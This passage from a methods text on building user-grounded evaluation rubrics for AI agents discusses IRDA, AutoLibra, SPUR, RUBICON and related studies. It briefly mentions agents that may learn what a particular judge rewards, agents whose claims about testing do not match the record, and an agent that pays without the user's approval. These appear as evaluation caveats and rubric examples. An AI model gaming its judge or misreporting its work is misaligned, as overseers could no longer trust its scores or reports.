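An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose researchers randomly assign users to one of two sets of runs by a shopping agent, which usually states the delivery fee in one set and usually omits it in the other. Users write criteria before and after judging their set. Then all the users give an overall judgement of the same 20 new runs, and independent raters apply each user's early and late criteria to those runs.

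| Measurement | If users are learning what they want | If users are fitting their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Late criteria of the two groups | Much the same, apart from failures that only one group saw | Different, with stricter demands about fees from users who usually saw them stated |
| Match between a user's criteria and their judgement of the new runs | Better for the late criteria | No better for the late criteria, even if they fit the old runs well |
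| Criteria after the groups swap sets | Few changes | Many changes, towards the new set |

The experiment also needs a third group who judge the 20 new runs without seeing either set of examples. This group would show whether the examples changed people's judgements as well as their criteria, which could make the two match even if the criteria didn't reflect how people would judge without the examples. Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues made this comparison.

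Until someone does, it makes sense to be more cautious about loosened criteria than added ones. When a user relaxes a requirement, the interviewer can ask, "If another agent got this right every time, would you want the stricter version back?" If the user says yes, the interviewer should keep the original wording and can use the anchors to give partial credit for coming close.

### A dialogue that helps people work out their criteria

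Blair and colleagues designed Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment on the assumption that people need help constructing their preferences. The system produces a model judge for each user. The judge uses that user's remarks, rather than a rubric, to decide whether new behaviour fits the user's definition of a value such as respect.

Their main test used a game in which a blue agent moves around a six-by-six grid containing apples and garbage. The grid has four orchards, one for the blue agent and one for each of three grey agents. The blue agent earns a reward for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. The user judges whether the blue agent behaves respectfully.

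The system begins with a pool of more than 1,000 trajectories and turns each trajectory τ into a list of numbers, φ(τ), recording where everything was at each step. An algorithm called k-means sorts the trajectories into k clusters of similar behaviour. From each cluster i, the system shows the user the trajectory closest to the cluster's average, μᵢ:

τᵢ = the trajectory in cluster i with the smallest distance ‖φ(τ) − μᵢ‖

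This lets the user see varied behaviour in only a few examples. For each example, the user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.

A language model then takes these explanations and a text version of the trajectories as input. It predicts which features the user may be relying on and suggests others. For instance, it might identify the agent staying in its own orchard as the user's likely main concern, and suggest that picking up garbage or taking other agents' apples could matter too. The user replies, and can explain the first examples again if their definition has changed. These steps are meant to repeat until the user says the definition is stable.

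Next, the system looks for cases it can't yet judge. For each trajectory in a separate pool, the language model gives a probability p₁ that the user would call it respectful and p₀ that the user would call it disrespectful. The uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90. The user explains the most uncertain trajectory, the system adds the explanation to its record, and the process repeats until the highest uncertainty falls below a chosen threshold. The judge then approves any new behaviour for which p₁ is greater than p₀. To save time, the studies ran each loop only once, so they did not test either stopping rule.

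Twenty-one people used the system to define respectful behaviour. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, a longer early version of the paper, list 12 behavioural features they used, including taking others' apples, getting in another agent's way, and picking up garbage before eating an apple. Some participants excused an agent for entering an orchard if the owner had intruded first. One participant used one feature and three used seven. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features.

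All 21 participants then labelled the same 50 trajectories. Their agreement was 0.336, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters. (The early version of the paper also gives 0.23 at one point, probably by mistake, since both versions report 0.336.) The average overlap between two participants, meaning the number of features both used divided by the number either used, was 0.357. That figure partly reflects how many features each person mentioned. Someone who mentions one feature can have an overlap of at most 1/7, or 0.14, with someone who mentions seven.

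In a second study, nine people decided whether a driverless car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone. These participants had more in common, with a kappa of 0.460 and an average overlap of 0.464. Eight of the nine considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic law.

The table shows how well different methods predicted each participant's labels. The respect figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would give 50%. The driving figures are ordinary accuracy. The neural networks learned only from labels, not from explanations.

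| Method | Respect (21 people) | Driving (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge built from the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Judge built without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each person, 30 labels each | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone, 30 labels from each | 48% | 77% |

In the respect study, the network trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than guessing, despite having 630 labels, while the networks trained on one person's labels did somewhat better. If people had differed only through carelessness, pooling should have helped. In the driving study, where people agreed more, the pooled network did almost as well as the individual ones.

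Blair and colleagues stress that their dialogue needed only four examples per person in the respect study and six in the driving study. But the driving dialogue took participants 18 minutes on average, whereas 30 labels at their average pace would have taken about 7 minutes and produced a better predictor. The network did have an advantage, since it received a list of 26 numbers describing each dilemma. When the personal networks had to learn from images instead, their accuracy was 67%, close to the dialogue's 65%. A browsing agent's trajectory has no such list, so explanations may be more valuable there.

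The gains from reflection, 9 and 12 percentage points, are also hard to interpret. The judge built without reflection had less information, because it lacked the users' replies to the guesses and suggestions. Extra critiques, collected in the same amount of time, might have helped just as much. In the 2024 account, this judge also used only remarks from before the reflection, but participants labelled the test cases afterwards. If the dialogue had changed someone's definition of respect, the judge's criteria were still based on the old definition.

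Five participants said the system's guesses and suggestions had affected their definitions, and two of them had come to think about respect in new ways. They may have reflected usefully or just gone along with a plausible idea, and asking people to explain their judgements can itself distort those judgements. The participants were also young people at the University of Waterloo, and the models are long out of date. The 2025 paper names GPT-3.5, while the 2024 version names GPT-4 Turbo for the guesses. A current model would probably make better use of the same remarks, but it might also be more persuasive.

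Researchers building a rubric can follow the same sequence without the software: show the user varied runs, collect critiques, state their best guess at the user's criteria, and then ask about borderline cases. They could also occasionally suggest an irrelevant criterion, such as whether the agent visited shops in alphabetical order. A user who readily accepts it is probably accepting other suggestions too easily.

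### Choosing a rubric when users disagree

Researchers first need to know how much users disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on representing varied human preferences, note that repeated observations can separate the two kinds of disagreement. For example, users could mark the same runs again a week later. If they matched their own earlier marks on 75% of runs and other users' marks on 72%, the differences between personal rubrics would mostly reflect each user's own inconsistency.

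Different weights can express how much two people care about the same behaviour, but they can't fix a disagreement in which people mean different things by the same words. In the EvalGen study, everyone had a criterion against hashtags. One participant meant that the model should not extract Nike from #Nike at all, while another wanted Nike extracted without the symbol. Both got a check that searched for the symbol, and it matched only the second participant's grades.

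**One shared rubric** makes scores comparable across users, agents and versions, and draws on every participant's remarks. It suits behaviour that nearly everyone judges the same way, and products that have to behave the same way for everyone. But a good average can hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures correctly predicts that 50% of people overall choose A, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

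**One rubric per group** can reveal such errors, provided the groups want different things and contain enough people. Dividing 60 participants by age, experience and budget, with two levels of each, produces eight groups with an average of 7.5 people. Wu and Bodhwani advise reporting the size of each group and comparing coarse and fine divisions on the same questions. They also suggest partial pooling, which pulls estimates for small groups towards the overall average. They warn against treating a demographic label as a description of what its members think, and against inventing differences on questions where groups agree. A separate rubric for older customers should therefore come from what older customers said and did, and may match everyone else's.

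If developers still need one number, they must decide how to combine the groups' scores. Suppose 90% of customers give an agent an average score of 0.8 under their rubric, and the 10% who use screen readers give it 0.3 under theirs. Weighting by the number of people gives 0.75, weighting the groups equally gives 0.55, and taking the lowest group gives 0.3. Weighting by numbers describes the typical customer, while taking the lowest score protects the people the agent serves worst. Equal weighting gives small groups more influence, but the result depends on how researchers define the groups, since splitting one group in two would double its weight relative to the other.

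**One rubric per person** best suits an assistant that works for the same user over a long period. It avoids averaging, but someone has to collect each person's criteria, and a score of 0.8 no longer means the same thing for different users. Letting the agent learn from normal use can reduce the effort. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) gave conversational agents a memory in which they recorded a user's preferences after each session and consulted them in the next. This generally improved results across 20 sessions with simulated users, with the largest gains in the early sessions. But one small model's task success fell by about 1% until the researchers trained it to write better notes.

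The simulated users each had three fixed preferences, so the experiment shows little about people whose criteria drift. Mehri and colleagues also ran a study in which 19 real people worked with an agent on coding, writing and problem solving over three sessions. The participants found the agent with memory more personalised, but noticed that it struggled to carry preferences from one kind of work to another. Likewise, a personal rubric for shopping may be a poor guide to how the same person wants an agent to answer email.

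**A shared rubric with personal weights** keeps the same criteria and anchors for everyone but lets users decide how much each criterion counts. In an invented example, two runs of a shopping agent both report truthfully, but only run A asks before spending and only run B shows the options it compared. A cautious customer weights asking before spending at 3, truthful reporting at 2 and showing the options at 1. A busy customer weights asking at 0 and gives the other two criteria the same weights as the cautious customer.

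| Weights | Run A: asks, shows only its choice | Run B: orders without asking, shows all options |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious customer (3, 2, 1) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Busy customer (0, 2, 1) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Average of the two (1.5, 2, 1) | 3.5/4.5 = 0.78 | 3/4.5 = 0.67 |

A rubric with the average weights would score run A higher for both customers, although the busy one prefers run B. Using each customer's own weights corrects this without marking the runs again. But if the busy customer finds the question annoying, an agent that asks should lose points. A weight of zero would only stop asking from affecting the score, and a positive weight would raise the score for asking as long as the anchor gives it a higher mark.

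A better solution in that case is to put the user's preference inside the criterion. The criterion could be "the agent follows the user's rule about approving purchases" instead of "the agent asks before spending". The wording is the same for everyone, and each user supplies the rule. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar structure to test agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agents received 130 incomplete requests from one fictional user and a history of 3,051 past activities. For each task, some criteria checked whether the agent completed the required actions, such as booking a table. Others checked whether it made the right choices for this user, such as the restaurant and the time. The agent could infer some of these choices from the history but had to ask about the rest.

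The best agent, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the action criteria but only 69.4% of the personal ones, and met every criterion in 47.7% of tasks. A rubric that only checked actions would have missed most of the agent's failures. The benchmark also includes ten tasks where preferences had changed. In one, a traveller had mostly chosen window seats but had recently switched to aisle seats. The rubric for these tasks requires the agent to follow the recent pattern, and a personal rubric for a real user also needs to be updated as preferences change. Real histories will be harder to interpret, because Ning and colleagues edited the data wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed.

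A shared rubric whose criteria leave room for each user's instructions is a sensible starting point for most agents. Researchers can add personal weights when users consistently differ from one another in how they rank good behaviours. They should reserve separate rubrics for people who mean different things by the same criterion and cannot agree on wording that covers both meanings. Users should not control every criterion. If a user could set the weight for truthful reporting to zero, the agent could mislead them without losing points.

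### When to stop revising and how to re-score

Researchers can check whether new runs still change the criteria, though they can't prove that the criteria will never change again. A workable rule is to judge runs in batches of about ten, each with varied behaviour and a few random runs, and to log every change and the run that prompted it. Researchers can stop once two batches in a row add no criteria and prompt no rewording that would change more than 5% of earlier marks. They then give the rubric a version number and try it on runs they set aside at the start. The batch size and the 5% limit are practical choices, and a team scoring an agent that can spend large sums may want stricter ones.

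This rule shows only that the criteria have settled for runs like those people have seen. Shankar and colleagues warn that users may need to rethink their criteria or grade again when outputs change. So researchers should show users a new batch whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or type of task, or when complaints arise that the rubric doesn't cover. If the new batch doesn't change the criteria, researchers can keep using the existing rubric.

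How much to re-score depends on what changed. If users change only the weights, the scores just need to be recalculated. If they add a criterion, raters must mark every earlier run on that criterion alone. If they reword a criterion, raters must re-mark the runs where the wording could matter. Suppose that after 34 runs, users reword a criterion so that an agent may buy without asking if the price is under a limit they set. The raters recheck all 34 runs on that criterion and change five marks from 0 to 1. If the criterion carries half the total weight, each of those five runs gains 0.5, and the average score rises by 5 × 0.5 / 34, or about 0.07. Without re-scoring, an agent tested before the change would score lower than one that behaved the same way after it.

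Raters should re-mark earlier runs in a new order and without seeing the old marks, so they aren't tempted to stick to judgements they no longer hold. If there are too many runs to re-mark, they can re-mark a random sample. If none of 40 sampled marks changes, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 8% of all the marks would change. If several change, the raters need to re-mark the rest. The researchers should keep the old marks on file under their version number and compare agents only on scores from the same version.

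## From users' remarks to named attributes

A formative study produces remarks such as "it found me a cheap flight, but then it just booked it". Before researchers can write criteria, they have to group the remarks by the kind of behaviour they describe and name each kind. They can do this by hand or mostly with a language model. Either way, the result depends on choices that the remarks alone don't determine.

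### Thematic analysis by hand

Thematic analysis is a method of finding patterns, called themes, in interviews and other qualitative data. Psychologists used it widely without agreeing on what it involved, so *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) provides a guide that divides it into six phases. Someone building a rubric spends most of the time splitting the remarks, labelling the pieces, grouping the labels, defining the groups and checking them against the remarks. The table shows a possible result for some invented remarks about a travel-booking agent.

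| Remark | Behaviour it refers to | Sign | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It found me a cheap flight, but then it just booked it" | Chose the lowest fare for the dates | Praise | Good value |
| (same remark) | Paid before the user had agreed to the flight | Complaint | Asking before spending |
| "Glad it checked with me about the extra bag" | Asked before adding a £30 bag | Praise | Asking before spending |
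| "It said the hotel was refundable, and it isn't" | Gave the wrong cancellation terms | Complaint | Accurate information |
| "We land at 11.40 and the last train is at 11.15" | Booked a flight that arrives after the last train | Complaint | A trip that fits together |
| "Nice that it kept me posted, but by the end it was every minute" | Reported progress during the search | Praise | Keeping the user informed |
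| (same remark) | Sent a message every minute | Complaint | Keeping the user informed |
| "Really handy" | None | – | – |

The analyst first splits each remark into single points and finds the behaviour behind each one in the trajectory. The analyst discards "really handy" at this step because it could refer to anything. Each remaining point gets a short label close to the user's own words, such as "just booked it" or "checked with me". The analyst then groups labels about the same kind of behaviour, whether the user was praising or complaining. The user with the unapproved flight and the user with the extra bag both want a say before the agent spends their money, so their remarks belong to the same attribute.

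Each group then needs a name and a definition. For example, "asking before spending" could mean that the agent gets the user's agreement before committing them to any cost, including optional extras. A wrongly quoted price would belong under "accurate information" instead. Finally, the analyst checks all the remarks against the definitions. A remark that fits none of them may need a new attribute, and one that fits two shows that those definitions overlap.

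A second person can repeat this last check. If they can't tell from the definitions where a remark belongs, the definitions need more work, because other people have to use the rubric. Agreement therefore matters more here than it does to some qualitative researchers, who regard coding as interpretation and see no reason why two analysts should agree.

Braun and Clarke object to the common claim that themes "emerge" from data, because it hides the analyst's part in choosing them. Another analyst could have put the late flight under good value, because a cheap ticket is no bargain if the user then needs a taxi. An agent could satisfy the good-value attribute by adding the taxi fare to its comparison. An agent judged by the attribute in the table would also lose credit for a dangerously short connection that costs nothing extra.

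### How finely to divide, and what to keep

An attribute called "booking well" would cover almost every remark but give a developer no useful information, while one called "asking before adding a bag on an airline's website" would apply to hardly any runs. To decide whether two behaviours need separate attributes, the analyst can compare them across runs. If the agent does well on one and badly on the other in some runs, they probably do. If the two nearly always go together, and users give the same reason for caring about both, the analyst can merge them. The result depends on which runs are compared, because an agent that never asks about anything will fail on flights and bags alike, but its successor may ask about one and not the other.

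An attribute can be worth keeping even if few people mentioned it. Braun and Clarke reject any cut-off, such as 50% of interviews, for how often a pattern must appear to count as a theme. In Clarke's own study of how 26 talk shows presented lesbian and gay parents, the six key themes appeared in anywhere from 2 to 22 shows. The count also depends on whether the analyst counts interviews, speakers or every occurrence. Counting people is usually the safest choice for a rubric, since one talkative participant may make the same complaint many times.

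Suppose one of ten participants says the agent emailed a scan of her passport to the wrong hotel. The analyst should check the trajectory to see whether this happened, then search the other runs for similar cases, because other participants may not have noticed. If it did happen, the analyst should create a separate attribute for it, such as protecting personal details, because a good average on a broad attribute like accurate information could obscure the problem. If one participant disliked the agent's cheerful tone, the analyst could reasonably wait until someone else raises it before adding an attribute.

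### How AutoLibra automates the analysis

A person can sort a few dozen remarks in an afternoon, but several hundred take much longer. AutoLibra, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses language models for most of the work and checks the result numerically.

AutoLibra starts with trajectories, each with one written comment. GPT-4o splits the comment into aspects and links each one to the part of the trajectory it refers to. An aspect consists of a behaviour, what the person said about it, and a positive or negative sign. For instance, one user praised an agent's consistent vacation plan but complained that the agent froze in the last couple of minutes, which gives one positive aspect and one negative aspect. Comments contained one or two aspects on average.

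A second model, o3-mini, then groups the aspects from all the trajectories into a set number of attributes. Zhu and colleagues first tried k-means clustering, but it mostly grouped aspects by task instead of by behaviour. So they told the model to group only very similar behaviours and not to tie an attribute to one website or character. Each attribute gets a definition, a list of good behaviours and a list of bad ones. For example, the complaint about freezing and another user's praise for a quick response belong to the same attribute, one as a bad behaviour and the other as a good one.

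Next, a model judge reads each trajectory and marks it on every attribute as +1, −1 or not applicable. The score on an attribute is the share of +1s among all the +1 and −1 marks. If the travel agent asked before paying in six runs, failed to ask in two and had nothing to pay for in four, its score is 6/8, or 75%.

GPT-4o then compares the judge's marks with what people said. For each aspect, it looks for a mark on the same behaviour with the same sign, so a complaint about an unapproved payment can match only a −1. Two figures summarise the result:

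coverage = aspects that match a mark / all aspects

redundancy = marks that match no aspect / all +1 and −1 marks

An aspect can go unmatched because no attribute describes the behaviour, or because the judge applied the right attribute but disagreed with the user. The first problem requires a new attribute, and the second requires a clearer definition or a better judge. Coverage doesn't distinguish between them, so researchers need to read the unmatched aspects to find out which they have.

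To decide how many attributes to use, AutoLibra generates 20 sets with between 4 and 13 attributes each. It keeps the sets whose coverage is within 1 percentage point of the best, then picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It repeats the search within two attributes of that number until the result stops changing, usually within three rounds. Zhu and colleagues also tried more elaborate searches, including genetic algorithms, but none did better.

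### Choosing between five attributes and eight

Suppose participants reviewed eight runs of the travel agent and their remarks contained 16 aspects. One candidate set has the five attributes in the table above. A second set also includes protecting personal details, avoiding needless messages and respecting seat preferences. To keep the arithmetic simple, each mark can match only one aspect.

| | 5 attributes | 8 attributes |
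|---|---|---|
| Aspects matched, out of 16 | 12 | 14 |
| +1 and −1 marks | 20 | 28 |
| Marks that match no aspect | 8 | 14 |
| Coverage | 12/16 = 75% | 14/16 = 87.5% |
| Redundancy | 8/20 = 40% | 14/28 = 50% |

If these are the only candidate sets, the best coverage is 87.5%, so AutoLibra's rule rejects any set below 86.5%. The rule therefore excludes the five-attribute set without considering redundancy and picks the eight-attribute set. The three extra attributes add eight marks, of which two match something a user said and six don't.

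The two newly matched aspects are the complaints about the passport and about a message every minute. The user who complained about the messages also praised the updates. The judge gives each run only one mark per attribute, so with five attributes it could agree with the praise or the complaint, but not both. A separate attribute for needless messages solves this. The judge disagreed with the user on the two aspects still unmatched, so a ninth attribute wouldn't help.

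The rule's choice is sensible here, but it would have been the same if the extra aspects had been about the agent's tone, because coverage counts every aspect equally. Researchers can reduce this risk by listing the serious complaints before clustering and rejecting any set that misses one.

The 1-point margin also means little in a small study. With 16 aspects, each is worth 6.25 points, so a set that misses one more aspect than the best set always loses, however low its redundancy. With 100 aspects, the margin allows exactly one extra miss. A small study would do better to treat sets within two aspects of each other as tied and read the aspects that separate them. That would still favour the eight attributes here, because of the passport.

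AutoLibra matches each aspect to the best mark for it and doesn't require one-to-one matching, so two remarks about the same unapproved payment could share a mark. If two of the 12 matched aspects shared a mark, only 11 of the 20 marks would have a match, and redundancy would rise to 45% with no change in the attributes or the scores.

### Whether unmentioned marks are surplus

The word "redundancy" suggests that a mark is wasted if it matches no user's remark, and sometimes it is. If a set contained both "asking before spending" and "confirming purchases", the judge would mark the same behaviour twice, and the user's one remark would match only one of the marks. A mark for respecting seat preferences may also be wasted, if nobody in the study cared about them.

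But redundancy also depends heavily on how much people said. With 16 aspects and 28 marks, at least 12 marks must go unmatched, so redundancy couldn't fall below 43% even if the attributes were perfect. If participants wrote twice as much about the same runs, the same attributes could look much less redundant. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 47% to 59% of the marks matched nothing people had said, although coverage reached 92%.

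People also tend not to mention behaviour they expected. In *The Verification Horizon*, a language model classified 20.0% of engineers' replies to a coding assistant as negative and only 3.5% as positive. An agent that asks before every payment may therefore earn repeated +1 marks that match no user remark, though the same users would complain if it stopped asking. Failures can go unmentioned too. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' study rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so a −1 that matches no remark may be the most useful mark in the set.

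Researchers can check whether the unmatched marks are surplus by showing users a sample of them, along with the steps behind each one. They could ask, "Here the agent chose a ticket you can't cancel and didn't say so. Is that right, and does it matter to you?" If users agree with 9 of the 14 unmatched marks and care about the behaviour, only 5 of the 28 marks, or 18%, are surplus. Including a few deliberately reversed marks would show which users agree too easily.

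### Evidence for AutoLibra

Zhu and colleagues tested the attributes on four main datasets. End users commented on 197 trajectories from CoGym, in which people work with an agent on tasks such as planning a trip. Five of the paper's authors wrote the comments for the other three datasets, covering 100 trajectories each from Sotopia, where agents play out social situations, and from WebArena and WebVoyager, where agents carry out tasks on websites. Each comment took less than five minutes. For each of these three datasets, AutoLibra built the attributes from about 80 trajectories, and the researchers set aside the other 20% for testing.

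Coverage levelled off at between 6 and 10 attributes, peaking at 60% for Sotopia and 88% for each of the two web datasets. It was less than 5% lower on the held-out trajectories, although 20 trajectories with one or two aspects each are a rough test. Removing the lists of good and bad behaviours from the attributes reduced coverage by up to 30%, with the largest drop on CoGym. This is a good reason to keep users' examples with each attribute instead of reducing it to a definition.

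The high coverage on web tasks shows that AutoLibra can organise comments from AI researchers who were told to name specific behaviours and avoid general praise. Customers will probably write vaguer comments. On CoGym, where users wrote the comments, the best coverage was between Sotopia's and the web datasets'.

People then checked 40 examples of each step for each of the four datasets and for a puzzle game. They fully agreed with 95% of the links between comments and behaviour, 92% of the judge's marks and 90% of the matches between marks and aspects. If errors in the three steps were independent, about 79% of cases would be correct at all three (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90). The gap between 60% and 88% coverage is probably too large for such errors to explain, but a gap of one or two points could easily be noise. The checkers judged the model's answers instead of labelling the examples from scratch,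 which makes agreement more likely. Nobody checked the clustering directly, because sorting more than 400 aspects by hand would have taken too long.

AutoLibra's attributes overlapped with categories that experts had made for the same datasets, and were often more specific. The WebVoyager paper had attributed 44% of failures to the agent getting stuck while navigating. AutoLibra divided this category into recovering from errors, avoiding repeated steps, navigating accurately and dealing with access barriers. It also found an attribute the experts had not listed, the quality of the final answer, which had a failure rate of 18%.

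AutoLibra also missed some of the experts' categories. The WebVoyager team had traced 25% of failures to the agent misreading what was on the screen, but none of AutoLibra's attributes covers this. Zhu and colleagues explain that AutoLibra analyses only behaviour, not its internal causes. However, their annotators also read the runs as text, without screenshots, so they were unlikely to complain about problems visible only in an image. In Sotopia, five of the experts' seven dimensions had no match. Some of these overlapped with broader attributes, but AutoLibra didn't pick up effects on relationships or breaches of social rules, which were rare. It could also miss a serious complaint made only once, so automatically generated attributes are worth comparing with a list from someone who knows the field.

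### Using the attributes to improve an agent

Zhu and colleagues also used the attributes to improve agents, including one that played Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing blocks of words around. In each of three rounds, two of the researchers collected 18 runs from 6 of the game's 40 tasks, used AutoLibra to produce attributes from comments on those runs, and rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores. Later rounds kept the old attributes and added new ones. For example, the first round had an attribute for recognising what it takes to win, and a later round added one for coordinating the smaller steps on the way.

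The researchers used the attributes to select training data for another agent, which browsed the web using a small Llama model. AutoLibra scored the agent's runs, and the researchers trained the agent on the top 10%. The table gives both sets of results as percentages.

| Round | Baba-Is-AI: average attribute score | Baba-Is-AI: tasks solved | WebVoyager: average attribute score | WebVoyager: tasks completed |
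|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15.8 | 33.3 | 45.9 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 28.2 | 40.0 | 53.8 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 61.3 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 69.9 | 39.7 |

The paper gives inconsistent success rates for Baba-Is-AI. They rise from 25% to 55% in the main text but from 33.3% to 52.7% in the table reproduced here. An appendix gives 30% to 55% for all 40 tasks and 33% to 53% for the 34 that were not used to produce the attributes, so the table probably covers those 34. If so, the table's gain of about 19 points is the fairest measure, because the engineers had not tuned the prompt on those tasks.

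It is less clear how much of the gain came from the attributes. The experiment had no comparison group of engineers who watched the same runs and rewrote the prompt without the attributes, and watching 18 runs closely would teach anyone a lot about what was going wrong. Also, according to the main text, the engineers ignored the success rate while editing, but the pseudocode in the appendix appears to have them continue until the game's own score rises. The same procedure did raise completion from 10% to 25% in MiniHack, a more complex game.

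The web experiment had a better comparison. Training on runs chosen by whether a judge thought the agent had met its goal brought no significant improvement, while training on runs chosen by attribute scores raised task completion by 4.9 points. But the agent had already trained on runs chosen by goal completion, so more of the same may have had little left to add. The average attribute score rose by 24 points over the same period, about five times as much as task completion. Some of the difference may be better conduct that a task check can't detect. The agent may also have learned what this particular judge rewards.

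### Learning from ordinary use

AutoLibra needs someone to comment on each run. Companies with a product in use already have many conversations in which people thank the system, correct it or repeat themselves in frustration. Microsoft researchers proposed SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics) to capture these signals from users' conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot.

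*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR, which starts with conversations that users have marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. GPT-4 reads each one and gives up to three reasons why the user seemed satisfied or dissatisfied. It then works through the reasons in batches, revising its list each time, until it has ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. For a new conversation, GPT-4 checks whether each sign is present and, if so, rates how much it probably affected the user, from 1 to 10. The overall score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

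SPUR learned from about 400 Copilot conversations and predicted whether users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down in other conversations with an F1 score of 75.4. (F1 combines the share of true cases a method finds with the share of its findings that are right, and has a maximum of 100.) Without the lists, GPT-4 scored 68.3. The lists depended on the product. For a booking chatbot, 6 of the 10 signs of satisfaction and 8 of the 10 signs of dissatisfaction differed from Copilot's. The chatbot's list included failed bookings, false confirmations and having to compromise on a preference, which would all apply to the travel agent. Using the chatbot's own lists instead of Copilot's improved F1 by 20.8%.

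Many of SPUR's signs, however, describe what the user does. The Copilot list includes the user expressing gratitude, asking follow-up questions and giving personal details. These signs help estimate satisfaction from a log, but a developer can't learn from them what the agent should do. They also fail when the user leaves without replying. Anyone building a rubric from such a list has to reread the conversations to find what the agent did that users thanked it for.

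SPUR also sorts every conversation into satisfied or dissatisfied, although many users show no sign of either. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which compared SPUR with a newer method, had to treat scores close to zero as neutral. Newer work, including *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), still uses SPUR for comparison.

*RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) adapted SPUR for an assistant that helps programmers debug code. Two authors, rather than the users, labelled 100 real conversations as good or bad according to whether each had helped with the debugging. They agreed on 17 of the 20 conversations that both labelled. The paper calls this 85% agreement "almost perfect", but if each author rated about half the conversations as good, kappa would be only about 0.70.

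SPUR keeps revising one short list, whereas RUBICON has GPT-4 write a large pool of simple statements, such as "provides a code snippet as a solution", and remove the duplicates. A program then picks ten statements that indicate a good conversation and ten that indicate a bad one, adding at each step the statement that best separates the scores of good and bad conversations. Biyani and colleagues built the rubric with 50 conversations and tested it on another 50.

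| Rubric | Gap between average scores of good and bad conversations (scale from −100 to 100) | Share it could label with at least 90% precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR, trained on the debugging conversations | 3.0 | 28% | 58% |
| SPUR's list for Copilot | 11.0 | 58% | 70% |
| The Copilot list, after an engineer replaced 7 of its 20 items | 11.3 | 64% | 76% |
| RUBICON | 27.4 | 84% | 76% |

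RUBICON separated good and bad conversations far more clearly than the list an engineer had edited by intuition, but both classified 38 of the 50 conversations correctly. Much of RUBICON's advantage came from telling GPT-4 what a debugging assistant is for and what makes a conversation work. Without these instructions, the rubric labelled every test conversation as good.

Choosing statements by how well they separate good conversations from bad ones works against statements about rare faults. Suppose 25 of the 50 training conversations are bad. A statement that scores 10 in one bad conversation and 0 everywhere else widens the gap between the two groups' average scores by 10/25, or 0.4 points. A statement that scores 10 in 15 of the bad conversations and 0 everywhere else widens it by 6 points. The program would drop the statement about the emailed passport in favour of one about almost any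 common annoyance. RUBICON suits a team that wants to monitor overall quality, but a team that needs to catch rare and serious faults would need to add those items by hand.

### A rubric built around complaints

The engineers' replies in *The Verification Horizon* come from 125,528 trajectories of a coding assistant in daily use at the company that develops the Qwen models. Here, unlike in RUBICON, the signal came from the users themselves. A model judge read each reply and recorded what the user had expressed about the assistant's previous turn, with a quotation as evidence. It separately recorded whether the user was being reasonable, a distinction that thumbs and star ratings can't make. For example, a user who scolds the assistant for failing to read a file that another program has locked is giving negative but unreasonable feedback. A user who says "Looks fine" about code with an obvious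 bug is giving positive feedback that doesn't show the work was good.

The judge sorted each complaint into one of six preset categories. Errors in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of complaints and misunderstanding the request for 21.1%. The rest concerned leaving something out, doing more than the user asked, inefficiency and poor communication. These shares partly reflect the sorting rules, because each complaint gets only one category and errors in the work take priority. A reply about both a bug and an unwanted change therefore counts only as a bug. A reply that contains both praise and a complaint counts as negative, which lowers the already small share of praise. Splitting replies into aspects would avoid both problems.

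The researchers then wrote a rubric around the six categories for runs where no user had replied. The most common complaints were about errors in the work, and users typically said that the code still didn't work. But the rubric hardly penalises an agent for failing code if it tested the code properly and reported the result honestly, because other benchmarks already measure correctness. Instead, one item scores whether the agent's claims about testing match the record. This is reasonable, but the category now measures something a little different from what those users complained about. Calculating the rubric's coverage on the original trajectories would show how many of their complaints it still catches.

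Some of the complaints also conflict. One user told the assistant "Do NOT wait for me", while another told it not to rush into changing code while they were still discussing the approach. The judge classified the first as inefficiency and the second as doing too much. The rubric has an item that covers both, on whether the agent asks when it should and acts when it should. Both users would probably agree with that wording, but it leaves the judge to decide when an agent should ask.

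## Writing criteria that different people score alike

An attribute names something users care about, but raters also need to know how to score it. Suppose the formative study of the travel-booking agent produced the attribute "asks before committing the user", and someone turned it into the criterion "the agent asks appropriately before committing the user". In one run, the agent shows the user a non-refundable £138 flight. The user replies, "Looks good. What about hotels?" and the agent books the flight. One rater thinks the user agreed to the booking, and another thinks the user only liked the flight. Both can defend their scores because the criterion doesn't define "appropriately" or "committing".

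### Rewriting one attribute

The rewritten version first defines a commitment as any step that spends the user's money or that the user can't undo for free, such as paying, leaving a deposit or cancelling an existing booking. It then replaces the vague criterion with three new ones.

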